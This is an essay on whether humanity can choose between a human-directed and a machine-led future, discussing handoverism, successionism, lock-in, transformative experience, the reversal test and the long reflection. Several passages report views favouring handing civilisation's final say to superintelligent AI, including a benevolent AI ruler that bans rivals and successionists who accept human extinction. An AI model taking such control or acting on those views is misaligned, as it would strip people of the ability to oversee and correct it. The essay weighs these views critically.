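# Can humanity choose between a human-directed and a machine-led future, or will every path be taken?

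## The two futures, and what it would take to settle the choice

As artificial intelligence (AI) takes on work that used to need human judgement, people have begun to disagree about who should direct civilisation in the long run. Some want humans to keep the final say. Others expect artificial minds to take the lead, and some of them would welcome it. By the end of 2026 the debate had reached the general press. Marshall (2026) wrote in the *TIME* article *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* that key decisions across global society could be about to pass from humans to machines.

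Most of the argument is about which future would be better. An earlier question is whether humanity can choose between them at all. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) describes three responses to the question of whether machines should replace us. A few people say yes, many say no, and some "clever ones" deny that there is a choice, or a possibility, to discuss.

In a human-directed future, people, or institutions answerable to them, keep the final say over the course of civilisation in the long term, however capable their machines are. In a machine-led future, artificial minds make the decisions that set that course, with or without human consent.

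*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sets out a plan for a human-directed future. Governments would cap the computation used to train and run AI systems. Companies would build what Aguirre calls Tool AI instead of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. These tools could be extremely capable. They would speed up medicine and science, improve teaching and help officials govern other AI systems, but a person or an institution would stay in control of each one.

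The physicist Max Tegmark has imagined a benevolent version of the machine-led future. A superintelligence (an AI far beyond the best human minds) has worked out what people want and runs the planet accordingly. It has divided the Earth into sectors with different laws, so that a religious person can live under religious law and a curious one can spend a week learning physics that no human discovered. Disease and poverty are gone. The AI bans weapons everywhere, along with building a rival superintelligence. People can choose their sector, but they have no say in humanity's overall direction, and some of them resent it.

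People who build AI take such scenarios seriously. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence arrives, and he thought nobody could now stop it from arriving. Teslo remarks that such views are common in San Francisco, but this is an impression she formed after living there for three weeks.

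### From tools to successors

The two futures are the ends of a range. Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, spoke for one end when he said AI could be "just a tool for us". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that he said this at a private symposium on the "Worthy Successor", an AI fit to inherit the world.

AI advisers are a step beyond AI tools. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, mention an American major general, William Taylor, who consulted ChatGPT on decisions affecting thousands of soldiers. They suggest that when an organisation sets its strategic goals, AI should supply analysis and leave the choice to the people who normally make it.

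Shared rule goes further and gives machines some authority of their own. According to an Axios report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, people inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believe humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Mowshowitz thinks it largely repeats talking points spread by Anthropic's rival OpenAI. Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, draws the whole range of arrangements as a slider that runs from "Today: humans" through points such as "President Claude" and "Parliament of Angels" to "God".

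The successionists, at the far end, regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand over the world even if our species died out as a result. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that this label hides a larger group, whose members reject machine heirs but want human beings to become posthuman by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Whether a civilisation of uploaded people would be human-directed depends on whether an uploaded person is still a human being, which the two definitions leave open.

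*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has a more useful test of where human direction stops than the amount of work machines do. It puts human agency on a scale from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong and effective influence). The test also includes whether people can still challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. Humans could be numerous and rich and still score close to 0. They could also delegate a great deal, or lose control for a while, without permanently losing the means to revise those arrangements, which is the outcome the paper treats as existential.

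Chin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by defining control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense always depends on who has it and at what level. A city whose machines run every train has given up control of the timetable, but if its council can still replace the machines or close the railway, it has kept control of the things that matter more. The council must be able to do this in practice, though. A final say gives it little control if nobody uses it, and officers and officials often defer to a machine's advice when they are short of time or unsure of their authority.

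### Who wants what

Aguirre thinks humanity should not build smarter-than-human general AI, at least for now. Mowshowitz lists the AI researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak among those who want to continue building while keeping humans in control. Barak proposes using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the rest. Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also rejects a "handover" of society. He questions the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable.

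Parekh uses the word "handoverism" for the idea that humanity will, or should, pass control of its future to AI gently and by choice. The prediction and the recommendation are separate claims, and Teslo's acquaintance held only the first. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) gives two arguments for the recommendation, that humanity has run the world badly and that standing in the way of something better would be parochial selfishness, but rejects them as an abdication. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps how speakers reason about AI risk, records a more practical argument from five of them. They say nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change already threaten us, and an AI that can solve problems humans can't is more likely to prevent our self-destruction than to cause it.

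The choice hardly arises for people who expect AI to take over many human tasks without overturning civilisation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "replacement doctrine". It contrasts this with a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over everyone else, and an "extinction doctrine", which holds that humanity will lose control of superintelligence and die out or be permanently disempowered.

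### Four conditions for settling the choice

A branch is one course that technology could take from a given point, and the society that goes with it. Settling the choice between branches requires someone able to decide for humanity, the competence to judge the options, the power to carry out the decision, and permanence, meaning that the decision holds over time.

It is hard to say who would decide. Chin and colleagues write that humanity as a whole has "no defined locus of authority" and no explicit objectives; its goals emerge from the dealings of billions of people and countless institutions. They don't rule out that it can act as one. The United Nations has set development goals in its name, and a large share of the world's states agreed to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Aguirre wants any irreversible step towards more sovereign machines to be taken by "humanity as a whole", but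 in his plan governments set the limits. So in practice a group of states would have to act for everyone, and anyone who dislikes the outcome could dispute their right to do so.

Competence means knowing enough about each future, and about what makes a future good, to compare them before living in either. Authority cannot replace this knowledge, since a united humanity could hold a fair world referendum without understanding the options.

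The laboratory employee's pessimism is strongest on the question of whether anyone has the power to enforce a choice. One possible source of that power is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its own supremacy. On the dominance doctrine, the winner of the AI race could become a singleton and shut down every rival programme by threat or force, but it would have no mandate to do so. Aguirre thinks that ordinary governments already have enough power, because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips and inspectors could check compliance through them. He thinks governments lack the political will. Teslo's account of the builders fits this view better than the view that stopping is impossible. In a remark that Mowshowitz quotes, she says that some of them want an outside force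 to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. That is a coordination problem, which may prove insoluble, though no law of nature makes it so.

A human-directed future is harder to settle on than a machine-led one, whatever its merits, because it leaves the choice open. *Keep the Future Human* concludes that if humanity holds back, it can still decide to go further later, once it has strong safety guarantees and has debated the matter worldwide. But if the means of revising a full handover to machines disappeared, the handover would be a lock-in, a state of affairs that can hardly be changed afterwards. One generation could therefore settle the choice in favour of machines, whereas every later generation would have to uphold human direction, unless some lasting authority ruled out the alternative.

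According to the wine objection, we are as unfit to make this choice as a child is to choose wine. This challenges our competence but not the other conditions. Someone who accepts it might postpone the decision until we know more, or hand it to a better judge.

Universalism denies that humanity's choice could be permanent. It holds that all viable branches will eventually come about, whatever anyone decides, where a viable branch is one that physics permits and that could sustain itself once begun. Even if humanity spoke with a single voice, had excellent judgement and could enforce its will for a thousand years, a universalist would reply that the forbidden branch was only delayed, or would begin somewhere else. The name is a label of convenience. "Universalism" has other meanings in theology and ethics, and no established school of thought about technology uses the name. A precursor of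 the idea is the principle of plenitude, the doctrine that everything possible comes to exist, which the historian Arthur Lovejoy traced back to Plato and which Aristotle already denied.

Universalism differs from the belief that machines are bound to win. A universalist expects the human-directed branch to come about as well, while the laboratory employee expects one branch to push out the rest. Both views contradict the position that the matter is open. Aguirre is among those who hold that position, and *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes the degree of human guidance over self-improving AI as "more of a choice rather than an inevitability".

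### Four strengths of the universalist claim

"Every branch will come about" can mean at least four things, and they differ greatly in what they leave for anyone to decide.

| Claim | Applied to a machine-led future | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone obtains the capability | A laboratory can build minds fit to run a civilisation | Whether to put them in charge of anything |
| Someone uses it | At least one group lets such minds govern its affairs | Whether the experiment lasts or spreads |
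| A society built on it survives | A machine-led society keeps itself going over the long term | How everyone else lives, and on what terms with it |
| That society becomes dominant | Machines set the course for the rest of the world too | Very little, for as long as the dominance lasts |

Each claim can be true while the one below it is false. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans, are an example. Chin and colleagues cite them as a case in which humanity noticed that the ozone layer was thinning, agreed on a ban and made it work. Manufacturers still know how to make CFCs, so they could do so again, whether or not they ever do.

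Suppose a back-street workshop illegally fills old refrigerators with CFCs. Someone is using the capability, but no society depends on it, and the police could quickly shut the workshop down. Suppose instead that one country had stayed outside the ban and kept its factories and cold stores running on CFCs indefinitely. That CFC-based society would have survived while its neighbours cooled their food by other means and ignored it. It would be dominant only if its practices came to set the terms for the others. CFCs were once the ordinary choice in much of the world and then lost that place, so even a claim of dominance, the strongest of these claims, can be true for a time and then stop being true.

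Each row of the table needs its own evidence. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is the hypothesis that all important basic capabilities will be obtained if scientific and technological development does not cease. It concerns only the top row. If it is correct, the capabilities behind Aguirre's gates will be obtained some day unless development stops, but people could still leave them unused.

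The bottom row has a logical problem. Leibniz called things compossible if they can exist together, and a human-directed society and a machine-led one cannot both be dominant in the same place at the same time. If every viable branch is to have its period of dominance, the branches must either take turns or be far enough apart not to affect one another.

The word "viable" also has to be used carefully. A branch that could sustain itself may still fail through bad luck or because its neighbours put an end to it. If a universalist then says the branch was never viable, universalism becomes true by definition, and we can no longer learn anything from it about what a decision can achieve.

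## The child choosing wine, and whether we can judge futures we have not lived

The wine objection concerns competence, one of the four conditions for settling the choice. A ten-year-old with a wine list can read the names and compare the prices, but she has never drunk wine, and her pick is no guide to which bottle is best. According to the objection, humanity is in the same position when it compares a human-directed future with a machine-led one. The argument runs as follows:

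1. To choose well between two ways of life, one must be acquainted with both.
2. No human being is acquainted with posthuman life, or with life in a civilisation that machines direct.
3. Therefore humanity's choice between the two futures is no better than a child's choice of wine.

Posthuman life is relevant here because either future could lead to it. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity (for health, thought or emotion) far beyond what any human today could reach without new technology. A human-directed civilisation might choose to enhance its members this way, and a machine-led one might do it for them.

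If being "acquainted" with a life means having lived it, nobody is acquainted with these futures, but people often choose well without such experience. Most people know they would rather stay out of prison without having been there. If it means only knowing a fair amount about a life, good choices do require it, but we may already have some of that knowledge. The objection is strong only if we can't learn what we most need to know about these futures without living in them.

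### Chimpanzees and vampires

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) writes that chimpanzees lack the mental equipment to understand what it is like to be human, with our ambitions, philosophies and complicated societies. He suggests that we may be just as unable to form a realistic idea of what a radically enhanced person would think and care about. We would lack the brainpower for it, as we do for picturing a 200-dimensional sphere or reading and remembering every book in the Library of Congress. He doesn't mean that posthuman thoughts would be logically beyond us, or that no sentence in our language could express them.

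Bostrom's 2008 paper makes a comparison closer to the child choosing wine. Young children find it hard to understand romantic love, or why adults make such a fuss about it, and Bostrom thinks we may all be like children with respect to the emotions that posthumans could have. A child has a reason to put off the decision because she will understand in a few years, but a chimpanzee never will, so it has no reason to wait. Bostrom thinks we should explore posthuman lives, because so large a range of unexplored lives probably includes some of very great value.

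The philosopher L. A. Paul describes a difficulty that more intelligence might not remove. In *Vampires and life decisions*, published by Oxford University Press, she imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. One painless bite would permanently give you strength, speed and intense new senses, but you would have to avoid sunlight, sleep in a coffin and drink the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends have done it, love it and urge you to join them, but they say they can't explain it to a mere human.

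The standard rule for choosing under uncertainty is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option and take the option with the highest total. Suppose you are certain that the bite will work and that you will live as your friends do. You then know all the probabilities, but you still can't apply the rule because you don't know how good that life would be for you. Refusing the bite doesn't avoid the problem, since you would need to know the same thing to tell whether staying human is better.

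The bite would also change what you care about. Perhaps you now love sunny mornings with your family but would find them dull as a vampire. You should then refuse the bite by your human values but accept it by your vampire ones. Your friends can't settle which values to use, since they judge as vampires and would say the same thing even if the bite had made them worse off but contented. Paul calls an experience like this transformative because nobody can know its value beforehand and it changes what the person values.

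The wine example understates the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of Vegemite, which most Americans have never tasted and which would probably leave them otherwise unchanged. A first glass of wine is similar. Falling in love teaches people something new and also rearranges their plans and priorities, and a change in who directs civilisation would be closer to that.

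In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) extends the problem to whole societies. A state's policy may change its citizens' standards, so that they welcome results they would have rejected in advance. Someone who trains as a doctor can watch other doctors, but radical enhancement has no role models or mentors yet, so Blackford calls it "doubly unknown". Machine rule has none either. If people who grew up under it said they were content, we would have to ask whether it had served them well or had only shaped what they wanted. Our own attachment to human direction raises the same question, since nobody alive has grown up under anything else.

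### Mill's missing judges

John Stuart Mill thought that experience could settle some comparisons of this kind. In *Utilitarianism* he argued that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one preferred by all or almost all people who have experienced both, leaving aside any feeling of moral obligation to prefer it. By this test, an adult who has drunk both grape juice and wine can judge between them, but a child who has drunk only grape juice can't.

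People seem to be bad at judging lives they have not experienced. Bostrom reports that many able-bodied people think life as a paraplegic would not be worth living, while most paraplegics find that theirs is. He also cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98. About 41% would not give up any of their remaining time in exchange for excellent health, and the people answering on their behalf expected them to give up significantly more than they would. Those people could have asked the patients, but we cannot ask anyone what it is like to live in a machine-led future.

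Bostrom builds what he calls a "Millian best-judge argument" on this evidence. If most healthy 90-year-olds want another year of life, that counts against a 20-year-old's view that 90 years is enough. But he also acknowledges that irrational fear of death might grow stronger as death approaches, which would distort the judgement of the people who know old age best.

Nobody qualifies for Mill's panel on the two futures. Human beings have lived only under human direction, and an artificial mind would never have been human. A person who became posthuman would have known both lives, but would judge them as a posthuman, just as Paul's vampire now judges as a vampire. Mill's test works best when the judge can still enjoy both things, as most wine drinkers can still enjoy juice. Someone changed as deeply as Bostrom has in mind may no longer be able to enjoy both.

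So the objection is right that humanity has no qualified judge. It doesn't follow that every other way of choosing is worthless.

### A child with no parents

Parents choose the wine for the family because they know more about it than their children do and care about them. Humanity has nobody in that role. A child alone in the house may choose badly, but she still has to drink something, and there is no adult there to choose for her.

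Some people would cast a superintelligent AI as the parent, and could argue that a mind far beyond ours is better placed to compare the futures. But it would never have been human, so it would lack the first-hand experience that the objection demands of us. Perhaps it could learn enough about human life from books and conversations, but then one can judge a life without living it, and the first premise is false. The AI might still be much better at this than we are. We would then need grounds for believing that it was competent and wished us well, and we may be no better at judging that than at judging the futures ourselves.

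The objection therefore does not support machine leadership, because anyone who votes for a machine-led future, or votes to let the machines decide, is choosing something that nobody has lived through. Ted Chu wants humanity to serve evolution on the scale of the universe by creating "cosmic beings" to succeed us, though by his own account the result would be far beyond our understanding. Blackford makes a related argument in reply, that neither reason nor morality obliges us to adopt such a goal when it serves nothing we already value.

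We know one side better than the other because we have lived under human direction, with its wars and famines as well as its achievements. But this helps us judge the next few decades more than the long term, because nobody has lived in a civilisation where humans have kept the final say for thousands of years over machines much cleverer than themselves.

A child who knows little about wine can also know that she shouldn't drink from a bottle of bleach. Extinction is the equivalent for humanity. Bostrom is sure that we must avoid it, along with any other permanent and drastic loss of our potential, even if he thinks we understand posthumans as poorly as chimpanzees understand us. He treats avoiding such losses as the one non-negotiable condition of exploring posthuman life.

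He also imagines someone killing the whole human race, instantly and painlessly, and replacing it with six billion very similar people. He says we should strongly resist this because it would mean six billion involuntary deaths, which the arrival of similar people would not make up for. The same reasoning applies to the successionists who would accept our extinction for the sake of better minds, so we can reject their view without having any opinion about what it is like to be such a mind.

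A child who wants to avoid poison may not know which bottle contains it, but a chemist can find out without ever having tasted wine. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) describe a "double epistemic predicament": we can't predict the long-term consequences of a large change, and even if we could, we might not know whether they were good on balance. The wine objection is about the second problem, evaluating the consequences. Whether an AI system would kill us is a question of prediction, and although it may be very hard to answer, we don't need to have been machines to answer it.

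Bostrom and Ord add that people face this double uncertainty whenever they marry or back a major social reform, and that some of these decisions are still wiser than others. If such ignorance made all choices equally bad, it would rule out most of the important choices people have made.

The comparison with poison is limited, because a child who spits out bitter medicine also thinks she is protecting herself. Her judgement is reliable only for outcomes that almost anyone would call a disaster, whatever else they valued, such as death from drinking bleach. It is harder to say whether a future in which people no longer work, or no longer govern themselves, would be a disaster.

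### Learning about a life from outside

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several philosophers who argue that we can know something about a transformative experience before we have it. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has helped to bring up a much younger sibling already has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Zimmerman and Ullman give the example of a yellow grape you have never tried. If you have eaten green and red grapes, you can reasonably expect the yellow one to taste something like them and make an informed decision to try it. Amy Kind thinks someone with a good enough imagination could start from babysitting and work up to imagining parenthood.

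How useful these methods are depends on which machine-led future we are judging. We know something about life in Tegmark's benevolent version because people have lived under absolute monarchs and colonial governments, some of them in comfort, and have left accounts of having no say. Life as an uploaded mind that keeps expanding its own intelligence is much further from anything people have experienced. According to the encyclopedia, the replies are weakest for changes as extreme as gaining or losing a sense, and radical enhancement could easily be more extreme.

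Statistics can mislead as well. To explain an argument by Sarah Moss, the encyclopedia gives a hypothetical case in which half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A pregnant woman who hasn't decided about the epidural can't treat 50% as her own chance of finding birth miraculous. The first generation to live under machine rule would have no figures to use.

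### Small trials and rules for choosing

If we can't know a future in advance, we could try a little of it. Bostrom says careful, incremental exploration may be indispensable, because we may not know which parts of ourselves we would be willing to give up until we know the options better. Blackford wants moderate enhancement to come before radical enhancement, with pauses to take stock and decide what to do next. The same approach could work for machine direction. A city might let machines run its buses and later its budget, and voters could take back control of either at the next election.

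Small steps can still add up to a transformation that nobody chose. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of love, smiling at someone or having coffee or dinner with them doesn't transform you, but after decades together you have become a person you could not have imagined. Pausing to reassess along the way helps less than one might hope, because people would be judging by values that the earlier steps had already changed.

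A trial inside a human-directed world also leaves out the most important condition, which is that no human government could step in if the machines failed. The city still has a national government that can do so. We would therefore learn little about a civilisation that machines direct as a whole, even from a century of well-run cities.

People can have preferences about how to choose even when they don't trust their preferences about the outcome. A child who can't tell claret from port may still want her parents to ask before they pour, or may prefer to wait until she is older. Paul's solution relies on a preference of this kind. She suggests that we stop asking what the new life would be like and decide based on whether we want to discover who we will become, which we can know now. Blackford thinks ordinary people already do something similar, because their values include some openness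 to acquiring different ones. He adds that if our ancestors had been better at predicting the future, they might have prevented changes we are now glad of, such as the decline of many sexual taboos.

Paul's advice is harder for a civilisation to follow than for a person. Some people would love to find out what humanity could become, others would be appalled, and a single worldwide decision would bind them all. Bostrom would let individuals choose their own enhancements, and he is wary of collective decisions about human nature because of the record of eugenics and Soviet totalitarianism. But individuals can't each choose separately who directs civilisation.

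### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord offer a way to judge futures better without living through them first. People tend to favour whatever they already have. In one experiment, researchers gave some students a decorated mug and others a chocolate bar, then let them swap, and about 90% kept what they had. The students may have grown attached to their gifts, but attachment is a less likely explanation for the results of a survey that asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among those with reliable service, 60.2% wanted to keep it, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In the second group, 58.3% preferred their own service and 5.8% chose the first group's.

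The reversal test checks for this bias. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, such as human intelligence, we ask her whether it would be good to reduce it. If she thinks that would be bad too, she is claiming that we are at a local optimum, where a small move in either direction makes things worse. Most points on a curve are not optima, so she has to explain why we happen to be at one. If she can't, we have reason to suspect that she prefers the present level only because it is the present level.

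Some cases have good explanations. Evolution has probably matched the size of our hearts to the size of our bodies. The cost of a change can also outweigh its benefits, as it might if the United States adopted the metric system, and sometimes the possible losses are too large to risk.

For the choice between human and machine direction, the quantity might be the share of important decisions that machines make. Someone who wants that share to stay exactly as it is today should explain why. But many defenders of human direction don't want that. Aguirre, for example, wants far more capable AI tools than we have now and objects only to giving up control of them. He can also explain why it would be dangerous to keep increasing the machines' share. It could end in a lock-in, which is a risk whether or not one prefers the present.

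Bostrom and Ord concede in a note that the reversal test tends to be less conclusive for very large changes, since a wide range of values is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognise, and that they overlooked a way to meet its burden of proof. The test can expose a lazy preference for today's arrangements, but it doesn't help us decide whether a machine-led civilisation would be better than a human-directed one.

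### Strangeness as a reason to refuse

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, thinks our inability to judge some futures is a reason to avoid them. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he argues that our moral judgements become less certain as civilisations move away from present-day humanity, until they no longer apply. It is unclear what murder would mean to a planet-wide mind, or to a digital being that can copy itself without limit. Hoel also believes that being human has a moral value apart from happiness. The drugged citizens of *Brave New World* are happy, but he regards their world as a dystopia because they have lost human relationships and ways of living.

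Hoel proposes the "Shakespeare test" for deciding whether a future is still human. A civilisation passes if Shakespeare's work still reflects something of its life and its members can still appreciate him. Hoel rejects a future of genetically designed superhumans, one full of AI systems that may not be conscious, and one in which linked brains merge into a single mind. The future he prefers could include space colonies and healthy lives of well over a century. He admits it might also include religious wars and another holocaust.

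Our inability to judge a future is not in itself a reason to avoid it. If our ethics really doesn't apply to a planet-wide mind, we have no basis for condemning one, yet Hoel calls such futures horrors. His argument depends on the separate claim that humanness is valuable in itself. People who accept that claim have a reason to refuse these futures without knowing what they would be like, just as someone can keep a promise without knowing what breaking it would be like. For everyone else, a future's strangeness is not a reason to choose or refuse it.

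Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, debating whether to raise its intelligence to the level of modern humans. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humour. If it had insisted on a future that its own members could appreciate, there would have been no Shakespeare. This is a good reply to Hoel, but it isn't conclusive, because we, like the vampires, approve of what we became by standards that came with the change.

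The Shakespeare test also doesn't distinguish a human-directed future from a machine-led one. The inhabitants of Tegmark's machine-led world could still fall in love, envy their brothers and put on *King Lear*, so they would pass. A human-directed civilisation would probably fail if it enhanced its members beyond recognition.

### Which decisions survive the objection

The wine objection undermines any decision that depends on judging what life would be like in a future radically unlike the present. If the world held a referendum on whether posthuman lives are better than human ones, the result would be worth little, whichever side won. It would be equally rash to hand civilisation over to machines permanently because we expect them to give us richer lives and to ban radical enhancement permanently because we expect enhanced lives to be empty. The objection also undermines a decision to let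 machines choose for us, unless we can independently check their judgement and motives.

Other decisions don't depend on that kind of knowledge. A government can stop a company from building a system that might kill everyone, because we already know enough about death to judge that outcome. It can require consent for human enhancement, allow a trial of machine management provided people keep the means to end it, and forbid irreversible steps.

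A standing refusal to give machines the final say is harder to assess, because people could have different reasons for it. Those who are sure that life under machines would be worse are claiming to judge a future they have not lived, like the child judging wine. But our inability to judge such futures supports people who refuse because they don't want to do something irreversible in ignorance. Their caution could still do harm. Bostrom points out that 150,000 people die every day without having had access to the enhancements he hopes for, and he takes this as a reason to move as quickly as safety allows.

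## Postponing the choice through a long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill propose that humanity, once safe from catastrophe, spend centuries or longer debating which future is best, taking no irreversible steps until the debate is finished. They call this the long reflection. It is the main practical answer to the wine objection because it accepts that we, like a child who can't judge wine, are not yet competent to choose, and it tries to give our descendants that competence.

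Supporters of a long reflection usually think of settling other star systems as the irreversible step. A permanent handover to machines would be another, and MacAskill was already discussing that case in 2018.

### From safety to an irreversible step

Ord sets out the plan in *The Precipice* (2020). He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six, counting both extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's potential. AI is the largest source of this risk, at about one in ten. In his plan, humanity's first task is therefore to reach existential security. *What is existential security* quotes his definition: "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". The risk has to stay low because even a small yearly risk makes disaster almost certain over a long enough time.

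Meanwhile people would keep their options open. MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill explains why. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he defended slavery, and MacAskill thinks we are probably making mistakes just as bad. So he would commit humanity only to things that almost any moral view would welcome, such as greater intelligence, empathy and knowledge of the world. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022) he compares history to molten glass, which people can shape until it sets. He fears that our values could become fixed too early if the world's cultures converged, or if somebody built a general AI that enforced one group's values. Prospect's reviewer agreed that a society should cultivate reason, reflection and empathy instead of committing itself entirely to one morality.

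For the debate that follows, MacAskill has imagined ten billion people working on the question for 10,000 years. Ord hopes such a debate would lead to the true answer, if moral questions have one, or at least to the answer people would converge on after ideal reflection.

Humanity would do nothing irreversible until after this reflection. Ord guesses that it should last "centuries (or more)", while EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists suggestions of up to millions of years. MacAskill points out that a civilisation might last for billions of years, so 10,000 years of thought would be like a person spending a few minutes choosing a career.

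### A way station

In 2025 MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years, with very rapid progress soon afterwards. On that timetable, people would face some of the largest decisions long before they had reached existential security. The same year he published *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays on how to improve the future if humanity survives. According to Brobin's (2026) *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, he argues that the best possible future is probably a very narrow target. If so, a civilisation could avoid every catastrophe and still fail to reach that future.

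In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill argues that when we don't know the final goal, we should aim for a "viatopia", a society on track for a future close to the best one, whatever that turns out to be. Similarly, a teenager may have no idea what career she wants but know that a good education will help. MacAskill contrasts aiming for viatopia with utopianism, whose designs for a perfect society have tended to appal later generations, and with what Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, solving the most urgent problems one by one. He thinks we can't use piecemeal engineering to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

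MacAskill's provisional list of conditions for a viatopia includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war. People would also need the motivation to reflect on their values, and institutions in which better arguments win over time. A long reflection is one way to meet these conditions, but he now allows for others. For example, a society might keep changing quickly in most respects as long as it protected its ability to change course. He also wants these arrangements to be hard to overturn, which would itself be a mild form of lock-in.

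### When it pays to wait

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until we know more. Suppose there are two irreversible futures, the better one worth 100 and the worse one 0. We can't tell today which is better, so choosing now gives us a 50% chance of getting the better one and is worth 50 on average. If reflection would raise that chance to 80% and nothing could go wrong in the meantime, waiting would be worth 80, and the option value would be the difference, 30.

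But we might lose the choice while we wait, for example by going extinct or because somebody forces a terrible future on everyone. If the probability of this is *r* and the result is worth 0, waiting is worth 80 × (1 − *r*), which is more than the 50 we get by choosing now only if *r* is below 37.5%. So we should wait if the risk is 10%, since waiting is then worth 72, but choose now if the risk is 50%, since waiting is then worth only 40.

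This limit applies to the whole period, so a longer wait requires a safer world. If the risk is the same every year, the highest yearly risk at which waiting still pays is:

| Length of the wait | Highest acceptable risk per year |
|---|---|
| 300 years | About 1 in 640 |
| 10,000 years | About 1 in 21,000 |
| 1 million years | About 1 in 2.1 million |

If Ord's estimated risk of one in six per century never fell, humanity would reach the 37.5% limit after about 260 years, which is a good reason to put safety first. Ord thinks natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes are much smaller, at less than one in 2,000 per century. At that upper bound, the natural risk over 10,000 years of waiting would be only 5%. Over a million years, however, the same rate would almost certainly destroy humanity unless we learned to prevent these disasters too.

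Nobody has measured the other numbers in the example. If we were already 70% likely to choose well, we could accept a risk of only 12.5%. If the best future is a narrow target and our odds today are 30%, we could accept 62.5%. The 80% figure assumes that reflection improves our judgement, but according to the wine objection, debate can't teach us what we could learn only by living in one of these futures. MacAskill has suggested that AI systems might create new moral experiences for us to learn from, which would help if sampling a future resembled living in it.

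Losing the choice may also be worth more or less than 0. If a group broke the wait and picked one of the two futures at random, we would still get 50 on average, so we would have lost nothing by waiting. A future full of misery could be worse than either. If we count it as −100, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk is below about 17%. A reviewer of *The Precipice* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* argues against Ord that keeping humanity alive so that it can choose later also risks locking it into a terrible future that it can't escape even by dying out.

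Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, doubts that the option is worth much in the cases that worry him most. He argues that careful, altruistic thinkers will use the option well if they end up in control, but that they will already have avoided most of the bad futures. He worries more that events will pass a point of no return while such people have no power. Gloor still gives option value some weight. In the example, his argument means we can't assume odds of 80% just because someone is still there to choose.

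The example also leaves out what is lost by waiting. Each year, the expansion of the universe puts more galaxies beyond our reach, though Ord, in a passage reproduced in *The precipice*, calls the relative loss "rather slow". The burden on the people who live through the reflection may matter more. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker (2020) asks why 500 generations should make sacrifices for people further removed from them than we are from the builders of the pyramids.

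### Hanson's world government

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the wait itself would be a disaster. In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021), he begins by observing that people's small choices tend to move together, and within a few decades can add up to changes that nobody could reverse except at enormous cost. No generation made a single decision to rebuild its cities around the car, for example, but reversing that change would now be ruinously expensive.

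Hanson argues that preventing irreversible change for centuries would require a world government much more intrusive than one that only guarded against nuclear war or pandemics. People would get used to a static world and might come to think of it as ideal. If ending the long reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could veto that decision. The regime might then last for ever, which is the kind of lock-in it was supposed to prevent.

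A defender can reply that the wait need only forbid changes that no later effort could reverse, so people could go on building cities and inventing medicines. That would make it much less stifling than Hanson's world, but someone would have to decide which changes are irreversible and which are just hard to reverse. With unlimited effort, people could reverse almost anything short of extinction, so a very strict definition of "irreversible" would permit almost everything, while a looser one would give whoever applied it a great deal of power.

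Hanson concedes that it might be possible to slow change in a few limited areas for a while. That may be nearly enough to postpone the choice between human and machine direction, since the main thing to forbid is permanently giving machines the final say. But his point about small choices still applies if machines could come to lead through thousands of separate decisions that each looked reversible.

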